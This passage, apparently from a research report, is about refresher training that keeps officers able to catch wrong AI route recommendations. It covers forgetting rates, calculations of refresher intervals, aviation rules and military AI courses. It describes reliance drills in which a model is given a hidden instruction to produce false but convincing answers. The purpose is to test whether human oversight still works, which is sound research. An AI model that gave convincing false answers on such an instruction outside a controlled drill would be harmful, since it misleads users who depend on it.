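If people forget at different speeds, one interval can't suit everyone. Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark, who helped develop the Predictive Performance Equation (PPE), report that they and their colleagues have validated it on tasks ranging from learning word pairs to medical skills training. In principle, a unit could use such a model to schedule each officer's refresher just before her skill falls below a set standard.

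The US Air Force tried something similar with trainees for pararescue, a job that combines combat rescue with paramedic work. In *Leveraging Machine Learning and Cognitive Science to Enhance Knowledge Retention* (Smith, 2023), 89 trainees received an app with 52 medical questions. An algorithm estimated how quickly each person forgot each answer and reminded them every one to five days to review those they were likely to forget.

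The 76 trainees who used the app spent an average of 100 seconds a week on it. They got 70 percent of the questions right on their first attempt and 81 percent on their last. Sixteen percent of them failed at least one performance assessment during the course, compared with 54 percent of the 13 trainees who never used it.

The app may not have caused that difference, because trainees chose whether to use it, and the instructor used the records to see who was dedicated to the course. Users who failed an assessment had spent more time on the app than those who passed, perhaps because they were struggling. Smith is also the chief science officer of the company that makes the app. Above all, no trainees practiced the same questions on a fixed schedule, so the pilot can't show whether personalized timing adds any benefit over regular practice.

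All but four trainees had stopped using the app by week 16 of the 25-week course. A personalised schedule that is efficient in theory may still fail if officers can ignore its reminders.

### Booster sessions against misinformation

The inoculation training described earlier is closer to judging advice than CPR is, and its effects also fade. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens and colleagues (2025) investigated why in five experiments with 11,759 people. Participants read a text, watched a video or played a game that taught them about misleading techniques. The effects of texts and videos could last for a month, while those of games faded faster. Boosters that strengthened people's memory of the original lesson helped maintain the effect.

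The researchers considered two main explanations for the fading, that people forget the lesson or that they remember it but lose the motivation to defend themselves against manipulation. They include both in their final account but give memory a central role. This fits the success of boosters that targeted memory, and the finding by Capewell and colleagues that a test straight after training helps the effects last.

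If the same is true of reliance training, reminding an officer how the aid fails would help her more than another message about how dangerous errors are. The reminder would be most useful for restoring her knowledge of the aid's faults. It is less clear that remembering a lesson would help her judge a borderline bridge report. In misinformation research, people often learn a small set of techniques to look for by name, but a route can be bad for reasons that no short list covers.

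### What to do in a refresher

Sending officers the course notes again is the cheapest refresher, but rereading is a poor way to make knowledge last. It feels productive because it helps at first. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Those who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81 percent against 75 percent) but less after a week (42 percent against 56 percent).

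An officer could therefore write down the conditions in which her aid fails and then compare her list with the correct one, since she might otherwise practise a mistake. But she could write a perfect list and still be unable to judge a route. She also needs to practise judging routes in specific cases, and the trainer has to decide whether to reuse the cases from the course.

| Refresher | What the officer does | What it should help | Main weakness |
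|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Reads the list of the aid's faults | Knowledge of where the aid fails | The benefit fades within days |
| Retrieval test | Writes the list from memory, then corrects it | The same knowledge, for longer | No practice in judging routes |
| Old cases with feedback | Judges the routes from the course again | Memory of those routes | She may recognise the answers |
| Fresh cases with feedback | Judges new good and bad routes | Judging the evidence, and checking if she has to open the report herself | Expensive to write |

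The last column partly reflects judgment, since no experiment has compared all four formats for reliance training.

Fresh cases should be better for override discrimination because an officer can answer old ones from memory. If she remembers that the route over the northern bridge was bad, she will reject it again and get a high d′ on repeated routes without judging them. That memory won't help her when the aid recommends a route over a different weak bridge. With a fresh route, she has to work out what makes it bad, as she does at work.

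She also needs to see good routes among the bad ones. If every case in a refresher is wrong, she can get full marks by rejecting everything, and the session may only lower her threshold for rejecting a route. Mixing good and bad routes makes her look for the difference between them. According to the discriminative-contrast hypothesis, people learn to tell categories apart by seeing examples of each close together. Chen (2021) discusses how this hypothesis relates to spacing, since interleaving (mixing categories) also puts a gap between examples of the same category.

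When people learn to tell categories apart, what comes between two examples of a category may matter more than the time between them. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people several landscapes by each of 12 artists. People were better at recognising an artist's style in new paintings if they had seen the artists mixed together than if they had seen each artist's work in a block. Kang and Pashler (2012) tested whether the gaps between paintings by the same artist could explain this, and found that adding pauses without mixing the artists did not give the same benefit.

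These results support mixed practice only indirectly. The participants took the test soon after they saw the paintings, so the results don't show that mixed practice makes a skill last for months. They show that mixing categories helps, but not that new examples work better than repeated ones. The participants also had no AI recommendation to consider. The case for fresh errors in a refresher rests mostly on the risk that people memorise old ones and on the narrow learning in the Berlin experiments.

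A refresher should vary the type of error as well as the individual case, since twenty new routes that all cross weak bridges would give practice with only one type. Variety is useful only up to a point, because practice on errors the aid never makes would take time away from those it does make. The best source of cases is probably a record of the aid's recent mistakes, which also keeps the exercise up to date when a new version of the software fails in different ways.

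## Choosing a refresher interval and checking that it works

A unit can calculate a refresher interval from the lowest performance it will accept, but plausible assumptions give results ranging from about one month to nearly two years. A fixed interval therefore works best as an upper limit, with earlier refreshers when the aid changes, when an officer returns from a long absence, or when tests show that the unit has started missing errors.

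### Working back from a standard

Suppose a course raises the share of wrong recommendations that officers override from 50 to 80 percent, and their commander wants that share to stay at 70 percent or more. Officers can then lose 10 of the 30 points they gained, so they must keep two-thirds of the gain. If S is the share of the gain they must keep and L is the time in which they lose half of it, a refresher is due after

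2L(1 − S) if the skill fades in a straight line, or

L × log₂(1/S) if it has a constant half-life.

With L at 6.5 months, the average for accuracy in movement skills, officers fall to 70 percent after 4.3 months if skill declines in a straight line and after 3.8 months if it declines with a constant half-life. These figures illustrate the method and aren't a recommendation, because nobody has measured L for overriding an AI aid. The table varies both assumptions, and each cell gives the interval in months, first for a straight line and then for a half-life.

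| Share of wrong advice officers must override | Half the gain gone in 4 months | Half gone in 6.5 months | Half gone in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 4.3 / 3.4 |
| 70% | 2.7 / 2.3 | 4.3 / 3.8 | 8.7 / 7.6 |
| 65% | 4.0 / 4.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 13.0 / 13.0 |
| 60% | 5.3 / 6.3 | 8.7 / 10.3 | 17.3 / 20.6 |

The four-month figure is roughly the time the German employees took to lose half of what they had learned about phishing emails, and the 13-month figure is twice the average. The standard and the rate of loss matter far more than the shape of the curve, which changes the interval by about a month at most unless the standard is very low. If officers kept this skill as well as the Ugandan pupils kept theirs, they would stay above 70 percent for about two years.

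A steep early loss would shorten every interval. On the line that Tatel fitted to the accuracy data, officers would fall to 70 percent after about three months. They would be below a 75 percent standard from the first day, because the line starts with a sixth of the gain from training already lost.

The calculation also uses only the unit's average rate. When the average has fallen to 70 percent, about half of the officers are below 70 percent. Suppose the officers' individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and the commander wants five in six officers above 70 percent. The average then has to stay at 80 percent, which is where the course left it, so no refresher interval is short enough. The unit would need a better course or a second person to check the routes.

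The standard also needs a limit on needless overrides. An officer whose d′ has fallen back to its pre-course level of 1.28 could still catch 70 percent of bad routes if she rejected about 18 of every 80 good ones. If the commander also allows her to reject no more than 10 percent of good routes, she needs a d′ of 1.81, so she must keep 62 percent of her gain in d′. If d′ fades at the average rate, the intervals become 4.9 and 4.4 months, half a month longer than before for the same officer and standard.

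A commander can choose the standard by estimating how many more bad routes an officer would catch with extra refreshers. With 40 recommendations a week, 3 percent of them wrong, an officer receives about 62 bad routes a year. If her skill fades in a straight line at the average rate and each refresher restores it fully, she misses about 16 of them when she takes a refresher each time she falls to 70 percent. Taking one at 75 percent requires twice as many refreshers and reduces the misses to about 14. Catching those two bad routes might be worth three more sessions if they would have put loaded trucks on a weak bridge, but probably not if they would only have delayed the convoy by an hour.

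### The calendar

Airlines are the best-known example of fixed refresher schedules. According to CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, an unofficial 2025 copy of US aviation rules, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and, in the past 6 months, either passed a check or completed an approved simulator course. Other pilots need a check or simulator training every 12 months. Captains also take a yearly line check, in which an examiner watches them fly a typical route.

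The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* (2024) requires every flight crew member to have a proficiency check every six months and a line check every 12, so a British co-pilot faces a check or simulator session at least twice as often as the US minimum. Neither rule gives retention data to support its interval, and two regulators working from the same forgetting curve would probably have chosen more similar intervals, so an army that adopted the six-month interval would be following a convention.

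The consequences of failing a pilot check may be more worth copying than the schedule of checks. A US airline pilot who fails a manoeuvre can get extra training during the check, but can't fly for the airline until they pass. An officer gains little from a retest if they fail it and go straight back to approving routes.

US rules also require pilots who have a valid check to have flown recently. According to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, an unofficial, continuously updated online edition of the rules, airline pilots as of July 2026 must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Those who haven't must make three under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Pilots who have just qualified on an aircraft must fly it for 100 hours within 120 days, and need refresher training or a check pilot's approval to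 extend that by up to 30 days. This stricter rule makes sense if people lose skill fastest soon after a course.

A similar rule for the convoy officer might require three corrected errors in 90 days, meaning wrong recommendations that she later learned were wrong, whether or not she had caught them. If she checks everything and learns the outcome of a quarter of her cases, she would average nearly four with an aid that is right 97 percent of the time. About one officer in four would still fall short by chance. With an aid that is right 99 percent of the time, about 86 percent would fall short. Most officers would then need seeded errors to stay in practice, as pilots need simulated engine failures because real ones are rare.

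### Events and failed tests

A fixed refresher interval can't allow for changes in the aid. Airline pilots must complete "differences training" before they fly a new version of an aircraft, whatever the date of their last check. AI tools change faster than aircraft. In August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Someone who had learned where one model tends to fail had no reason to expect the others to fail in the same places.

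A full refresher after every update would take too much time if updates arrive monthly. A unit could first run the new version on a fixed set of old cases with known answers. If the errors look the same, officers need only a notice. If new types of error appear, officers need practice on those and a corrected checklist.

Other events could trigger a refresher, such as a return from long leave, a move to a post with a different aid, or the approval of a bad route that caused trouble. The officer who approved the route will learn from the experience, but her colleagues will only hear about it.

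| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow forgetting | An update or a drop in checking between dates |
| Event | Outdated knowledge, loss during an absence | Gradual decline in someone who uses the aid every day |
| Failed test | Decline from any cause, if the test includes the right errors | Small losses, and losses in individual officers |

A failed test is the most direct trigger for a refresher because it responds to an actual loss of skill rather than a predicted one. It is also the only one of the three triggers likely to show that Baker needs a refresher, since she uses the aid daily, never goes on leave and has stopped checking its output. She may start checking again if she knows she is being tested, so the test has to resemble her ordinary work.

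### What the US military requires

Recent American requirements cover AI training in general but include little about repeating it. The Marine Corps' *MANDATORY COMPLETION OF THE BASIC ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE COURSE* (2026) requires all active-duty and reserve Marines to finish an online course of about 45 minutes by the end of 2026. The order states that this is a one-time requirement, not an annual one. Marines who join later have 12 months after entry-level training to take the course.

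Under the order, the course is meant to make Marines aware of AI, in the hope that they will go on to experiment with AI tools to work faster. The order doesn't mention practice at rejecting wrong answers. Yet the service already expects Marines to have that skill, since it instructs GenAI.mil users to verify results independently before putting them in official products (Smith, 2026, *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*). A Marine who took the course in June 2026 could have done its practical exercises on GenAI.mil before ChatGPT and Grok were added, and nothing in the order would require that Marine to return for more training.

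In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon is also making AI a mandatory part of training for its cybersecurity workforce. Mark Gorak, the official who announced this, gave no refresher interval in the remarks she quotes, but he said the department wants to test job candidates on realistic tasks in a simulated network, with a strict time limit and AI to help them. The department could easily include some wrong AI advice in such a test, and could repeat the test after hiring.

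In the annual defence law, Congress also gave the Pentagon a year to add AI to the cybersecurity training that all its personnel must take (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). The added content covers the security problems AI creates, not when to override its advice.

None of these documents sets a date for checking whether people can still catch an AI's errors. Other services and countries may have rules that do.

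### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes running such a check with a reliance drill, an exercise that deliberately makes a real AI system worse to see whether its users notice. An investigator changes some of the AI's answers by hand or instructs the model to mislead. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini usually matched a heart sound to the right disorder, but named the wrong one when given a hidden instruction to produce a false and convincing answer.

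That method takes little effort, but a model set up to deceive may make different mistakes from one set up to help. An officer could learn to spot invented errors and still miss the week's lag in the road data. Using the aid's own recorded mistakes avoids this problem.

A missed error also doesn't prove that someone relied too much on the AI. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. An officer who can't read a bridge report would have approved the weak bridge even without the aid. An examiner can distinguish over-reliance from lack of skill by testing the same officer on similar routes, or other officers on the same routes, with no AI recommendation.

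Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. Missing the picture creates no danger, but a planted route becomes a real order as soon as an officer approves it, unless something stops the order.

A drill in live software therefore has to keep the officer's decision from reaching anyone who might act on it. Hunter and colleagues suggest this for doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. The system would prevent doctors from sending anything during a drill, and they could suspend drills when a message was urgent. For convoys, the software could hold back every planted route, show the officer the answer as soon as she decides, and replace the planted route with the aid's original recommendation.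 Someone also has to confirm afterwards that no other planner copied the bad route while it was on screen.

For military command and control, where operators watch for hostile activity, Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills. They want long sessions in a separate training environment, which would reproduce some of the fatigue of a real watch. They are right to rule out live drills for decisions that are urgent or hard to reverse, but a live drill with a reliable block could be defensible for a supply run planned for next week. It would also measure whether officers open the bridge report during routine work, which an announced exercise can't do.

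### The risk of teaching suspicion

People who know that their software may show them planted errors could start rejecting all its advice. A drill that scores only the planted errors would reward them for this. Suppose an officer catches 8 of 10 bad routes but also rejects 16 of 40 good ones. Her d′ is about 1.1, which is lower than before she took the course. Each drill should therefore also score her decisions on good advice, which are easy to collect because most advice is good.

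Hunter and colleagues recommend a debrief after each drill to explain that the AI is both useful and fallible. They also worry that drills could make staff anxious or push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors. They would begin with a simple warning for people who miss an error and move to a course only if the problem continues. Vicente and Matute found that warnings have inconsistent effects, so a short practice session may be a better first step.

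Planted errors also raise the aid's actual or apparent error rate. If a commander uses them to double the error rate in live work from 3 to 6 percent, an officer with a d′ of 2.12 who weighs misses and false alarms equally should catch about 41 percent of bad routes instead of 28 percent. This may be a benefit, since it keeps her looking for errors. But because her threshold shifts with the error rate, her threshold in an exercise where 20 percent of the routes are bad is a poor guide to her threshold at work. Comparisons over time are fair only if every test contains the same share of errors.

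### How little one drill shows

Ten planted errors are too few to certify anyone. The table shows the range of true catch rates compatible with each of four test results, all with an observed catch rate of 80 percent.

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the officer's true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

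An officer who catches 8 of 10 errors could be nearly perfect or no better than she was before the course. Only the test with 100 errors rules out a catch rate below 70 percent. If a fifth of the routes are bad, that test requires 500 routes, which is more than 12 weeks of her normal work.

Changing the pass mark doesn't solve this. If she requires 7 out of 10, about 12 percent of officers who have kept their full end-of-course skill will fail, and about 17 percent of those who have lost the entire gain will pass. If she requires 9, almost nobody who has lost the gain will pass, but 62 percent of the fully skilled officers will fail. The stricter mark might still be sensible if failing leads only to half an hour of practice, but it would be unfair to remove someone from a post for failing to reach it.

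Live drills produce evidence even more slowly. Hunter and colleagues suggest altering perhaps one email in a thousand. At that rate, an officer who receives 40 recommendations a week would meet a planted error about every 25 weeks and would need nearly five years to meet ten. Her skill would change many times in those years, so the combined results would not show how skilled she was at any particular time.

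Groups are much easier to measure than individuals. If 30 officers each judge ten planted errors and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the unit's average is accurate to within about six points. A commander can therefore use a drill to decide when the whole unit needs a refresher, long before there is enough data to tell which officers need one most.

### A trial that would settle the interval

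The rate at which trained officers lose override skill is unknown, but a fairly ordinary experiment could measure it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a protocol for testing what people retain after checking claims with an AI, and many of its precautions apply here. Trattner's later test removes the AI, so the main change needed is to keep the aid in that test and make it wrong some of the time.

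Officers who will use the aid at work would take the same course. A computer would then randomly assign each of them to a single test, at the end of the course or one, three, six or twelve months later. Each officer would be tested only once so that no one could relearn the skill from an earlier test. At each date, the researchers would also test officers randomly assigned to wait for the course, to show how much people learn from the job alone.

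Measuring the effect of testing itself would require two more groups. Both would take the end-of-course test, then one would retake it at six months and the other at twelve. If they did better than officers tested for the first time at those dates, the end-of-course test would be acting as a refresher. Trattner recommends a similar split between people who take an intermediate test and people who don't.

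Every officer would judge about 100 new routes, 20 of them bad, under the same time limit and with no feedback until the end. The researchers would rotate sets of routes between dates, so that a difficult set wouldn't be mistaken for forgetting. They would use different sets within a unit, because officers discuss the routes with each other. They would also keep the aid's version fixed for the whole year, or include errors from both versions if the developer changed it.

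The results should include d′ and c, along with the share of wrong advice and the share of right advice that officers overrode. Responses to the first bad route should be reported separately, since practice during the test may improve responses to later ones. Logs of which reports officers opened, and of how they used the aid during the year, would help to distinguish forgetting from skipped checks.

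About 30 officers in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent if their individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, but too few to set a precise interval. Each group's average would be uncertain by about five points either way, which equals about two months of decay at a loss of 2.3 points a month. Cutting the uncertainty to one month would take roughly four times as many people. These figures are rough, and Trattner advises researchers to simulate the whole design before choosing a sample size, because differences between test items add uncertainty too.

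Soldiers change posts often, so many would miss their test. If a fifth of them drop out, the researchers have to recruit 25 percent more people than they need to test. Dropout can also bias the result, since officers who skip a twelve-month test may be the ones who stopped using the aid. Trattner recommends estimating the effect for everyone originally assigned and reporting how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the people who missed the test.

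He suggests a first delay of 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups when the training is for professional use. Hunter and colleagues' own proposed trial of reliance drills would last only an hour. About 150 medical students would answer questions, and one group would get one or two planted errors with feedback. That would show whether a drill makes people more careful for the rest of the hour, but not how many months to leave between refreshers.

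Even a precise forgetting curve wouldn't prove that refreshers work, so a second trial would randomly assign trained officers to refreshers every three, six or twelve months, with the same total practice time over the year. The researchers would test each officer once, on a randomly chosen day, rather than testing everyone at the end of the year as the CPR trial did. The average score for each schedule would then show how well officers catch errors on a typical working day, counting the days just before a refresher.
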